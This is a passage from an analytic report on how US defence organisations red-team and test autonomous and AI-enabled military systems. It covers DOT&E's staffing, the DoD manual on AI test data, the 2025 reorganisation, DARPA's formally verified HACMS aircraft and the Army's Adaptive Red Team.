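More recent reports do not suggest that the shortage has ended. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported DOT&E's view that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI and cyber warfare. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, says that demand for adversarial cyber tests is still rising and that the Department needs more red teams, fully staffed and trained in new methods of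 attack. DOT&E also planned to study the effect of recent cuts in the testing workforce. The assessment programme continued in fiscal 2025.

### When the exercise forbids the attack

Staffing is only one reason the tests are weak. In 2021 DOT&E reported that the people who run exercises seldom let troops experience realistic cyber effects, because these might disrupt other parts of the training. Their reluctance is understandable, since a red team that shut down a headquarters' network on the first morning would leave hundreds of people who had come to practise moving supplies with little to do. But if the controllers block an attack, the troops could go home believing they withstood it.

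A year later, DOT&E still had little data on whether units could keep operating under attack by an advanced enemy, more than ten years after the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered realistic cyber conditions in all major exercises. Adding red teamers would not have changed the controllers' rules.

These limits make good results hard to interpret. In at least two commands in 2022, red teams could not break into the network, or could not move around inside it after the command had given them access. DOT&E credits the commands with hardening their networks. That may well be the reason, but the same report describes a large gap between the red teams and advanced enemies, so a better attacker might have succeeded.

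Conditions improved somewhat in 2023, when Indo-Pacific Command led a shift from training exercises to more realistic "mission rehearsals". DOT&E welcomed the change and said it would require more red teams.

### Whether an overbooked team can learn the mission

A red team can be fully independent and still know too little about its target. If it attacks a new system every few days, it will tend to use methods that work almost anywhere. DOT&E's analysis of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 found that red teams preferred stolen passwords and other credentials to software flaws. This is consistent with that tendency but doesn't prove it, because real attackers also like stolen credentials, which carry less risk of detection.

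Stronger evidence comes from 2021, when DOT&E compared its red teams with what intelligence agencies reported about advanced enemies. The most frequent gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weaknesses in technique, unrealistic rules and the lack of a coherent plan for a whole campaign. Overbooking could easily cause the shortage of time and the poor planning, and perhaps some of the weaknesses in technique, but it has nothing to do with the unrealistic rules. The teams also lacked some knowledge because much of the intelligence about advanced enemies was too highly classified for them to use fully.

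However, a team can draw on other people's knowledge when it has no time to acquire its own. DOT&E has brought together engineers, operators, intelligence specialists, red team members and programme staff to work out what an enemy could do with information stolen from a weapons programme. In exercises, it uses specialists who translate a cyber attack into its effect on the mission. Broad experience also helps, because basic mistakes such as reused passwords recur, and a team can find them without months of study. In 2018, simple attacks still too often threatened to disrupt missions.

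The argument seems right about some weaknesses and wrong about others. A busy team could probably take over the patrol boat's shore station with a stolen password, and the Navy would want to know that. The team would be much less likely to discover the beacon, or to notice that the boat's duty to give way makes it easy to trap. Overbooking therefore makes a clean result less informative, more than it reduces the value of a successful attack. DOT&E similarly warned in 2018 that tests without a fully representative enemy could create false confidence.

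DOT&E has repeatedly asked for more staff. In 2022 it recommended much higher pay, faster hiring and more work from home, because private firms were attracting the Department's best operators with high salaries and remote work. Recruits can take over routine work fairly soon, but they can't immediately replace someone with ten years' experience. The teams also need rare expertise. DOT&E's list for fiscal 2025 includes AI and systems that exchange data by radio, both of which matter for an uncrewed boat. Relatively simple radio attacks caused serious disruption in the tests and exercises of 2022 and 2023.

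Automation could save the Pentagon's existing experts some time. In 2018 DOT&E proposed automated attacks to supplement the teams and allow continuous testing of new systems, and in 2023 it began a project to find tools for tasks the teams already perform. Record-keeping is a modest but promising example, because red teams had traditionally collected their data by hand. Software can also repeat a known attack after every update, which no travelling team could do. Neither use requires knowledge of a harbour, but someone with that knowledge must still decide which attacks are worth repeating.

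Earlier testing could remove simple faults before the certified team arrives. The 2024 instruction tells acquisition officials to bring in cyber red teams as early as possible. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, noted a new guidebook on developmental cyber testing, published that June, and a manual awaiting signature. The manual had its official number by March 2026, according to the change record in *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). But cyber red teams may support developmental tests as well as operational ones, and if the same people do both, testing earlier adds to their bookings.

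A table-top exercise, where participants talk through possible attacks, uses much less of the experts' time. A harbour pilot, a navigation engineer and one experienced attacker could spend two days discussing attacks on the patrol boat without needing permission to access any network. The engineer would know about the beacon, and the pilot would know how fishing boats behave at dawn. The Navy would still need a red team to test whether the false signal works at sea, but the team could begin with that question.

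## US rules for testing autonomous systems

The Pentagon's rules for cyber red teams deal with breaking into networks. They give testers little help in deciding whether the patrol boat's classifier has really learned to recognise a dinghy, or which pictures to test it with. The main rules on that are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued for the operational and live fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. (Live fire testing examines whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons do the damage they should.) The military services and defence agencies must follow the manual. In September 2025 a different Pentagon office published a non-binding guidebook for developmental testing.

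### What testers may see and developers may not

The manual gives testers both access and independence, mainly through its rules on data. Testers get almost everything the developer has, and they keep one set of data to themselves.

The programme manager must make sure testers receive the training data, its documentation and the technical specifications of the AI models. Testers also help shape the purchase contract so that it gives them access to the developer's computing environment, trained models and training methods. The navy can get these terms more easily before the contract is signed, because afterwards the patrol boat's builder could claim the training pictures as its property and refuse to hand them over.

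Under the manual, a programme divides its data into four sets.

| Dataset | Who works with it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer, with access for testers | Teaches the model, and may not be the basis for judging its performance in operations |
| Validation | Developer, with access for testers | Checks the learning and tunes the model's settings |
| Test | Developer and testers | Lets both sides measure the trained model in the same way |
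| Independent test | Testers, with help from a trusted agent | Shows how the model copes with examples its developer has never seen |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other three sets. It has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For the patrol boat, testers might photograph the harbour's fishing boats in winter through a salt-smeared lens. If the builder trained the classifier on clean summer pictures from another port, the shared test set could easily come from the same collection, and the classifier would do well on it. The winter pictures would be a harder and more useful test.

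Withheld data loses some of its value each time testers use it. If they report that the boat missed low grey hulls at dawn, the builder can collect pictures of such hulls and retrain the classifier. The navy wants that repair, but testers can then no longer use the same dawn pictures to check how the boat handles something new. The manual suggests, but does not require, letting the independent set grow over time, which would partly solve this problem.

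The trusted agent helps the testers choose the test data, maintain it and keep it from the developer. (In cyber red teaming, the same term means an insider who knows about an attack in advance.) The programme manager and the test organisations set up this role together, so the programme keeps some influence over who protects the data. A test agency that wanted to stay independent would probably insist on an agent whose career did not depend on the patrol boat.

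The manual also puts experts in AI or autonomy, learning models and data on the joint test team. They bring technical knowledge, but an expert in neural networks may never have seen the place where the system will operate. Finding enough of these experts may also be hard. In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E said the Department needs skills in software integration and data analytics because testers must process large amounts of data to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems.

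### Attacks on what the machine has learned

Live fire tests must include evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction attacks. Evasion means deceiving the model while it is in use, for example by painting a smuggler's dinghy to look like a buoy. Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to build the model, for example by adding pictures of smugglers' boats labelled as fishing boats. Interrogation means querying a system to learn how it responds. Smugglers could do this by driving past a patrol boat repeatedly and noting what makes it follow them. The manual defines extraction loosely, as retrieving information from data with AI techniques. Security specialists usually use the term to mean stealing a model or what it has learned, perhaps from a captured boat.

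Such attacks can reveal weaknesses that an accuracy score does not show. Suppose the classifier labels 98% of 5,000 withheld pictures correctly. Its 100 errors may involve all kinds of craft, or they may all be dinghies painted like buoys. The score is the same either way, but in the second case smugglers could get past almost every time by painting their dinghies the same way.

Testers must also examine the model as part of the complete machine and with the people who use it, which avoids the narrow focus on models that Majumdar and colleagues criticise. But the manual sets no minimum effort for the four kinds of attack, so a test agency could presumably try one crude paint scheme and record that it had tested evasion. The manual refers testers to companion documents for the procedures.

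The manual requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after the machine enters service. The programme manager must write down what will trigger another round of tests, and test organisations must support monitoring of the machine in use, including the ability to return to an earlier software version. Together, these rules come close to requiring continuous red teaming. However, the programme manager drafts the triggers and also pays for any delay. If the triggers are too lenient, a retrained classifier could be deployed at sea without being red-teamed again.

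The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward; generative AI, which produces text, images or other content; and "other advanced types of AI". DOT&E planned to update the manual when test procedures for these types matured. The manual covers the patrol boat's picture classifier, but if the builder used reinforcement learning to teach the boat how to intercept a fleeing craft, the manual would not cover that part. The boundary is not entirely clear, because test plans must take account of "hallucinations", a problem associated with generative AI.

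The manual was still in force in July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date and no recorded changes, so the exclusions still applied.

### Repeated attack in the 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense wrote its September 2025 guidebook mainly for independent government teams that test autonomous systems during development. The guidebook advises these teams to repeat vulnerability tests routinely, vary the methods of attack and adapt the tests as they learn more about the system. It also advises them to build simulated adversaries, some controlled by AI, and to check whether each layer of defence works. When they find a weakness, they should work out how it would affect the mission.

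The guidebook also recommends dedicated red teams after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. A red team working on a boat in daily use can try to exploit it or make it fail under conditions that no test range reproduced. The Department admits that this work needs people and money for as long as the system is in service, and that it may disrupt operations.

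Maintaining the equipment and people for repeated attacks also costs money, and the attacks wear out the machines, so a programme may need to buy extra ones for testing. The most serious limitation the Department lists is that testers' assumptions about the adversary may be wrong. In the patrol boat's simulation, for example, programmers might give smugglers fast boats that race for the harbour at night, while real smugglers might drift in on the tide. Running the simulation 10,000 times would then produce precise results about tactics the smugglers don't use. Someone would have to talk to the harbour police or read last year's arrest reports to discover the mistake.

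The Department also notes that many military testers lack experience with autonomy, while many software and AI specialists have never worked in military testing. Autonomous machines depend on data links that an enemy can jam or falsify, and small, carefully chosen changes to an input can deceive a learned component. Often no operator is present to notice when something looks absurd. Few proven test techniques exist for these vulnerabilities, so testers cannot rely on a checklist.

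Testers also need mission knowledge because their results can change how the military plans to use a machine. An earlier companion guide, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), asks testers to inform the people who write those plans as well as the engineers. If a test showed that the patrol boat could not tell vessels apart in fog, the navy might keep the boat in port on foggy mornings, which would be quicker than retraining it.

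### Fifty issues found before a flight

The Department of Defense guidebook's best evidence for the value of expert knowledge is a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft that a neural network would control in flight, described in a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before it flew, a team of experts examined it again using System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

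In this method, analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they then ask whether harm could follow if a controller failed to give it, gave it at all, gave it at the wrong time, or held it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for the circumstances that could produce each unsafe command.

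The team found that the neural network's commands to turn the aircraft about several axes could lead to hazardous situations. The protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate. Some procedures for passing control between human and machine were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre intended to make the return to human control safe might itself have been unsafe. In all, the experts raised 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

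Analysts use the method to work out which questions to ask, but they need knowledge of the aircraft to answer them, such as what happens if the network rolls and pitches it at once, or how long a pilot needs to regain control. The Department warns that results can vary widely with the analysts' skill in the method and the participation of experts in the field. Since the earlier safety processes had missed the 50 issues, the case supports having people who know the aircraft well review it again. The evidence would be stronger if a second team without that knowledge had analysed the same aircraft and found fewer issues, because any careful second review might have found some of them. The count also depends partly on how analysts divide up the issues.

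The experts looked for ways the aircraft and its crew could get into danger without anyone trying to harm them, and the changes concerned how to conduct the flight tests. The experts did not play an enemy or test an attack, so this was not a red team result.

The two kinds of work can still help each other. A hazard analyst studying the patrol boat would ask what happens if it gives way for too long, and might note that heavy traffic could leave the channel unguarded. A red teamer who read that note would ask whether somebody could create the traffic on purpose, and would soon think of using the three dinghies.

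### Stating what the machine must never do

In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that autonomous machines need negative requirements, which state what they must never do, in addition to the more common requirements for what they must achieve. Negative requirements include safety boundaries, forbidden behaviours and the conditions for abandoning a mission. Fasano is a Navy submarine specialist and Silva is an engineer on attack submarines. They use uncrewed undersea vehicles as their example because these work for long periods out of contact with people.

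The proposal would have programmes derive each prohibition from a known hazard or a policy, trace it through the design, and test it in realistic scenarios. A separate piece of software, called a sidecar container, would enforce the prohibitions even when developers change the mission software. Testers would recheck the machine against the same prohibitions after every update.

Fasano and Silva wrote for programme managers and engineers, but a negative requirement, which states what a system must never do, also gives a red team a clear target. Suppose the navy specifies that the patrol boat must never leave its assigned area. If a red team lures it across the boundary once with a false beacon, the boat has broken the requirement, even if it behaved well on the other 99 days. If the requirement were to "detect most small craft", people could still argue after an attack about whether the boat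 had met it. After a software update, the red team can use the beacon again to see whether the boat still crosses the boundary.

An enforcement component may share the machine's weaknesses. If the sidecar and the boat both get their position from the same false beacon, the sidecar will keep the boat inside a boundary that is in the wrong place. A red team should therefore find out which sensors the sidecar uses. It should also look for harms that are not on the list because nobody thought to forbid them.

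Prohibitions are also difficult to write. In an example from the Department of Defense's guidebook, engineers tell a robot arm not to touch objects in its workspace, but it has to touch a tool to pick it up. If they list the forbidden objects instead, the list will miss something that later enters the workspace. The patrol boat could face a similar conflict if the navy ordered it never to obstruct civilian traffic and never to let an unidentified craft pass. An attacker who discovered this conflict could send a craft that forced the boat to break one of the rules.

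The thesis bases its framework on existing guidance and cases. It applies the framework to a representative undersea programme only on paper and does not measure whether it makes a real vehicle safer. Its diagnosis still seems sound, because a tester can hardly show that a machine stays within limits that nobody wrote down.

### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered an immediate reorganisation of DOT&E, the office that had issued the manual five months earlier. According to the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the order allowed the office 30 civilian positions, including at most one senior executive,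 and 15 military posts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, gives the number of authorised civilian positions in each part of DOT&E. The totals in the last row are sums of GAO's figures.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
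| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources disagree about the office's size before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, including 82 civilians. A letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites 126 civilian positions and attributes that number to GAO as well. The three sources agree that the order left 30 civilians. By January 2026 the cyber programme, which works with the red teams, had recovered almost completely, while the land warfare group had about a quarter of its former positions.

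The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the fall to several factors, so the staff cut may explain only part of it. A programme that leaves DOT&E's oversight list must still follow the manual on AI testing, but it no longer needs the DOT&E review and approval that the manual requires for listed programmes.

Staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. These officials have an interest in getting their colleagues back, and they gave no count of faulty weapons, but GAO itself concluded that the office had less capacity for oversight. DOT&E also lost access to test data it already had for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.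 By then, programme managers were supposed to be giving testers more data.

### What remains of the office's independence

Supporters of the order argue that DOT&E can fulfill its legal duties with fewer people. Hegseth expected the order to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The services' own test agencies carry out operational tests, so testing can continue under a smaller DOT&E. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and DOT&E gained a technical director. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that the office had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations.

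In their August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the cut. They also raised the loss of the senior executives who served as deputy directors. According to GAO findings quoted by Warren's office, such executives had put the testing office on more equal terms with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A less senior official may find it harder to tell an admiral that the patrol boat is not ready.

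The letter also asks whether the services or defence companies helped decide which programmes would leave the oversight list. If they did, they would have influenced the oversight of their own work, but the letter offers no evidence that this happened. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid some tests.

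DOT&E still reports to the Secretary and to Congress, so the order left its managerial independence formally intact. Its leadership is less securely independent. The president normally nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains, but Hegseth gave the duties to Quade, then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. The office's financial independence is weakest. No patrol boat programme could take its money, but the Secretary, who wants weapons delivered faster, could cut its budget by nearly 80% with a memorandum. Congress has since required him to request enough money for the office to do its work, but Warren and Norcross argue that he is not doing so.

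By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also withdrawn DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from public view. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's explanation that enemies could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them. That concern is reasonable for new reports, but the old ones were public for years and could already have been copied. The public also learned about the shortage of cyber red teams from these reports. If new ones stay behind a login, outsiders will struggle to find out whether programmes follow the manual or whether anyone has tried to fool the patrol boat.

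## The DARPA helicopter that its red team could not take over

Between 2012 and 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid one group to rebuild the software of several vehicles and another to break into them. The attackers had already broken into the same vehicles before the rebuilding began, so the programme, called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), allows a before-and-after comparison, which is rare in red teaming.

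The builders relied on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design or program has a stated property. If a tester sent the patrol boat's radio 10,000 garbled messages and none crashed it, some other message still might. A proof could rule out a crash for every possible garbled message, provided its assumptions hold.

### Two aircraft and an easy first attack

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed the experiment for DARPA and describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). The aircraft team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Every researcher could examine the quadcopter's open-source software, but only people with ties to Boeing could work on the helicopter. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

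DARPA assumed an enemy who had no physical access to the aircraft but knew everything about it, including its source code. It concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy could use one against many vehicles at once. The red team of professional penetration testers spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take control of the quadcopter from its operator in flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, a paper by the builders Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team got into the helicopter within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, another paper from the project, explains that the attackers could then have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

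The rebuilding had three phases of 18 months each. After each phase, the builders handed working vehicles back to the red team, which checked that they were both secure and still able to do their jobs. The second check mattered because an aircraft that ignored every radio message would be safe from radio attacks but useless. The first rebuilt quadcopter kept only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between satellite waypoints.

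### What the builders changed

Both aircraft have a flight computer that controls flight and a mission computer that communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The builders added a mission computer to the quadcopter so that the quadcopter would resemble the helicopter. The helicopter's original mission software was one large program running on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest, including the commands sent to the flight computer.

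The builders ran this software on top of seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. In seL4, a program can use something, such as a connection to the flight computer, only if it holds an electronic permit that names the thing and the permitted use. If the camera program has no permit for that connection, an attacker who rewrites the whole program still cannot use the connection.

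Boeing's engineers made the change gradually. They first ran all the old mission software on seL4 inside one virtual machine, a simulated computer, but this step did not make the software any safer. They then divided the software into separate compartments and rewrote the most important parts. The camera software still ran on its own copy of Linux, with whatever weaknesses that copy had.

The builders wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language they had designed to prevent common memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of its allotted memory. Attackers often use such errors to run their own code. The builders used Ivory for all of the quadcopter's flight control functions and for critical parts of the helicopter's software.

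They also made a formal model of each aircraft's components and connections, and checked it against stated properties, such as that the aircraft carries out only well-formed commands from the ground station. Each component has a contract listing what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. A tool then tries to prove that the whole system has the property if every component keeps its contract. If the proof fails, the tool produces an example of how the property could be violated. On the helicopter, engineers used this tool to verify that a ground station could not give orders beyond its level of authority. Another tool generated the system's configuration from the same model, so that the aircraft would match the design they had checked.

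### What the proofs covered

Fisher and colleagues report that, across the whole system, the quadcopter's software was free of memory errors, discarded every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and eventually acted on every proper message that reached it. The last result does not rule out jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The table shows the coverage in more detail.

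| Part | What the proofs or tools established | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The code matches its specification, and programs can read or change each other's data only with permission | Hardware faults, start-up code and information leaking through timing |
| Components in Ivory | No memory errors | Whether the code does the right job |
| Architecture model | The system has the stated properties if all components keep their contracts | Whether each component keeps its contract, which required separate checks |
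| Build tool | Programs on the kernel exchange messages correctly | Most of the tool itself |
| Operating system of the helicopter's flight computer | Nothing | Its resistance to an attacker who got past the mission computer |
| Camera software | Nothing | Everything, so the builders assumed an attacker might control it |

According to DARPA, the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more cautious. It acknowledges that the reasoning from the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole system was still informal, and that the tools did not yet prove the system secure overall.

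The kernel's proofs also depended on the processor. The same paper lists the complete set for one type of ARM chip. The quadcopter used a version of the kernel that hosts other operating systems on such chips, and for that version the paper lists only the proof that the code matches its specification. It lists no completed proof for x86 chips, the type in the helicopter's original mission computer, and Cofer and colleagues do not mention a replacement. If Boeing kept that chip, the red team's attack on the helicopter failed partly against code that nobody had proved correct. The builders had good reason to expect the isolation to hold there too, but they did not have a proof.

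### A foothold given on purpose

After the second phase, the red team spent another six weeks trying to break into both aircraft remotely and failed. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) dates the helicopter's test to the summer of 2015. In a harder test, DARPA gave the red team full administrative control of the compartment that ran the camera software and let it install any program there. The team could wreck the camera software but could not escape the compartment or disturb the rest of the aircraft. It repeated the attack on the quadcopter in flight, destroying the camera software while the aircraft kept flying normally.

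Giving attackers a foothold lets them start by testing the isolation behind it. If the red team had needed to break into the camera software first, it might have spent all six weeks on that. The result also doesn't depend on which flaw lets an attacker in. Suppose the navy gives its red team control of the patrol boat's camera program and the team cannot reach the rudder. That result will still be useful if someone finds a new flaw in the camera program next year, as long as the kernel and the compartments have not changed. This makes foothold tests particularly suitable for software that changes often.

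However, the red team started where the defence was best prepared, because the builders had designed the compartment on the assumption that an attacker would take it over. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash. An enemy who stole an operator's identity would have a better starting point than the red team had, because the rebuilt software would carry out any order.

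In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB device that someone had plugged in during maintenance. McKenna (2017) reports in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* that, in the original software, the virus spread from the program that recorded flight data to the camera controls and made the camera fold away. The helicopter could use its camera for guidance, for example to circle a point on the ground, so the crew had to abandon the mission. In the rebuilt version, the virus stayed in the recording program. The rogue camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace, but it also failed.

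The USB attack shows why knowledge of the mission helps even in a technical test. The attackers could make the flight useless without touching the flight controls, but only because they knew the aircraft navigated by its camera.

A safety pilot was on board and did not have to touch the controls. DARPA reports that two test pilots were on board and that it was confident enough to risk their lives. The flight was less risky than that suggests, because people on board could take over. The red team had already tested the isolation on the ground, so the flight mainly showed that the protections worked at full speed on a real aircraft.

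### What full access added

The red team had the design documents, source code, finished programs and results of the builders' own analysis. It also took part in design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*. The Pentagon's cyber red teams, by comparison, usually have a week or two with a system they may never have seen.

This makes the failed attacks much stronger evidence. When an outsider fails to break into the patrol boat in a week, perhaps the boat is secure, or perhaps the attacker spent the week working out how its radio messages are laid out. HACMS largely removed the second explanation. A flaw could still have survived, but it would have to be one that professionals missed with the code in front of them. (How far any number of failed attacks can lower an estimate of risk is a separate, statistical question.)

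The red team's place in the design meetings also carried the usual risks of embedded checking, and Cofer and colleagues call the team "friendly adversaries". DARPA hired the team, so it did not depend on Boeing, but DARPA had also paid for the technology and wanted it to work. The public accounts come mostly from builders and sponsors, and they quote the red team's final report only briefly, although it is favourable. The team found no memory failures, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components, and judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". Cofer and colleagues do not explain what the exceptions were.

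HACMS also doesn't fully isolate the value of proofs, because the builders changed several things at once. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, so ordinary encryption would have stopped at least one of the first hijackings. Dividing the software into compartments would probably have helped even if the kernel had not been proved correct. A third aircraft with the same new design but no proofs could have shown how much the proofs contributed, but none of the published accounts describes one.

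In August 2021, DARPA invited the public to try to take over the quadcopter at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Visitors were offered wireless access to an isolated virtual machine on the mission computer, according to Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the programme for the convention's aviation section. The aircraft was switched on but could not fly. The DARPA manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* said nobody took it over.

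The DEF CON trial attracted people DARPA had not chosen, and anyone could have studied the quadcopter's published code beforehand. But the demonstrations ran for a total of 12 hours over two days, while a single tester working full time for six weeks would have about 240 hours. Neither account gives the number of people who tried or how hard they worked. A successful attack would have been important, but the failure to take over the quadcopter adds little to the evidence from the earlier tests.

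### Why a proved system still needs attackers

Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, told Quanta Magazine that the red team's failure was no surprise: "It's consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check." The check is useful because a proof only applies if its assumptions are true and its specification describes the right behaviour.

CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, illustrates the first condition. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming language researcher, tested a range of compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. Those in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. He found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler he tested, but none in CompCert's, which had been verified.

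A red team can therefore use a proof's list of assumptions as a guide to where to attack. The seL4 project's published list includes the hardware, the start-up code and direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor. The kernel's proof would not rule out an attack on the patrol boat in which a camera with a malicious chip uses this access to overwrite another program's data, though other hardware could prevent it by restricting what the camera can reach.

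Errors in a specification are harder to notice. Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research gave Quanta the example of a program that sorts numbers. A programmer might specify only that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. If the program receives 7, 3 and 5 and returns 1 and 2, it provably meets the specification, and someone would have to look at the output to notice that the specification was wrong.

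In its last phase, HACMS gave both aircraft a verified geofence, software that overrides other programs to keep the vehicle inside a set area. A geofence like this would stop malware from steering the patrol boat out of the harbour. But like Fasano and Silva's sidecar, it would fail if it took its position from a false beacon, even if its code had no errors.

The proofs did not cover learned perception. Quanta reported in 2016 that researchers did not yet know how to write a formal specification for drone software that uses machine learning to make probabilistic decisions. Isolation can stop a hacked classifier from interfering with the patrol boat's engine, but it cannot make the classifier recognise a dinghy painted like a buoy. A proof would not help against the three dinghies either, because in that case the boat's rule about civilian traffic is itself wrong.

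### The work in 2025 and 2026

The methods spread beyond the two aircraft. Andronick (2019) describes an autonomous Army truck that also received the kernel. In 2017, DARPA gave the helicopter's builders a contract to apply their tools to Navy programmes. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says that many tools from HACMS and its successors have gone to the armed services for further development and use. It also claims that DARPA's tools can prove the absence of exploitable weaknesses in nearly all current and future military systems.

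That claim seems too strong. According to the same document, some of the methods require a high level of expertise, training takes time, and the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. Designing and writing seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software so thoroughly, and recommended proving the correctness of the parts that protect everything else. DARPA's statement is more believable if it applies only to those parts.

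Updates are another obstacle because a person may have to repair the proof when a programmer changes verified code. A computer can recheck the old proof and show where it no longer works. DARPA's PROVERS programme is developing tools to reduce the repair work and to help engineers without specialist training. If it succeeds, the patrol boat's builder could recheck the proofs with every monthly release instead of waiting for a red team's next visit, though repairing a proof might still delay the release.

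The gaps in the seL4 kernel's verification have narrowed slowly. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a 2019 set of slides, listed unverified start-up code and simplified treatment of memory caches among the limitations. The project's current statement, *What the Proofs Assume*, still says both areas could contain faults, although people have reviewed them by hand.

Many drones still run software with the kind of memory errors that HACMS removed from its quadcopter in the first 18 months. UNLV's *Nefeli Georgilas* describes a master's student's DEF CON talk on PX4, flight software common in commercial autonomous vehicles, including military-grade drones. She analysed weaknesses that an attacker could exploit remotely, including memory errors of this kind.

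## Field attacks on prototypes and AI-enabled vehicles

The software specialists who attacked the helicopter didn't need to know how soldiers would use the aircraft for much of their work. During some of the same years, the US Army ran attacks that depended heavily on such knowledge. Soldiers playing farmers and shopkeepers tried to get past prototype sensors at a mock outpost in California, while other soldiers used the sensors to stop them.

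On 3 October 2009, up to 350 Taliban fighters partly overran Combat Outpost Keating in Afghanistan, killing eight Americans and wounding 27. *Adaptive Red Teaming on Developmental Technologies* (Klopfenstein, 2015), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reports that the Army believed the attackers had exploited equipment it had rushed to the battlefield without fully testing it. Later in 2009, the Pentagon and the Army set up the Adaptive Red Team to examine such equipment as an enemy would, while its developers could still change it.

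### A week at a mock outpost

The four people who ran the team had organised field experiments for Special Operations Command but had no experience of red teaming, so they took a two-week course in 2010. The course taught them to challenge battle plans, and they had to work out for themselves how to apply its methods to a camera or a generator.

Every three months the team invited companies and government laboratories to bring about 25 technologies to a week of trials, usually at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base with a replica outpost. These included sensors, radios and power sources, and a few were closer to autonomous systems, such as an uncrewed aircraft and software that recognised human activity in video. The team did not pay developers to attend or to fix the problems it found.

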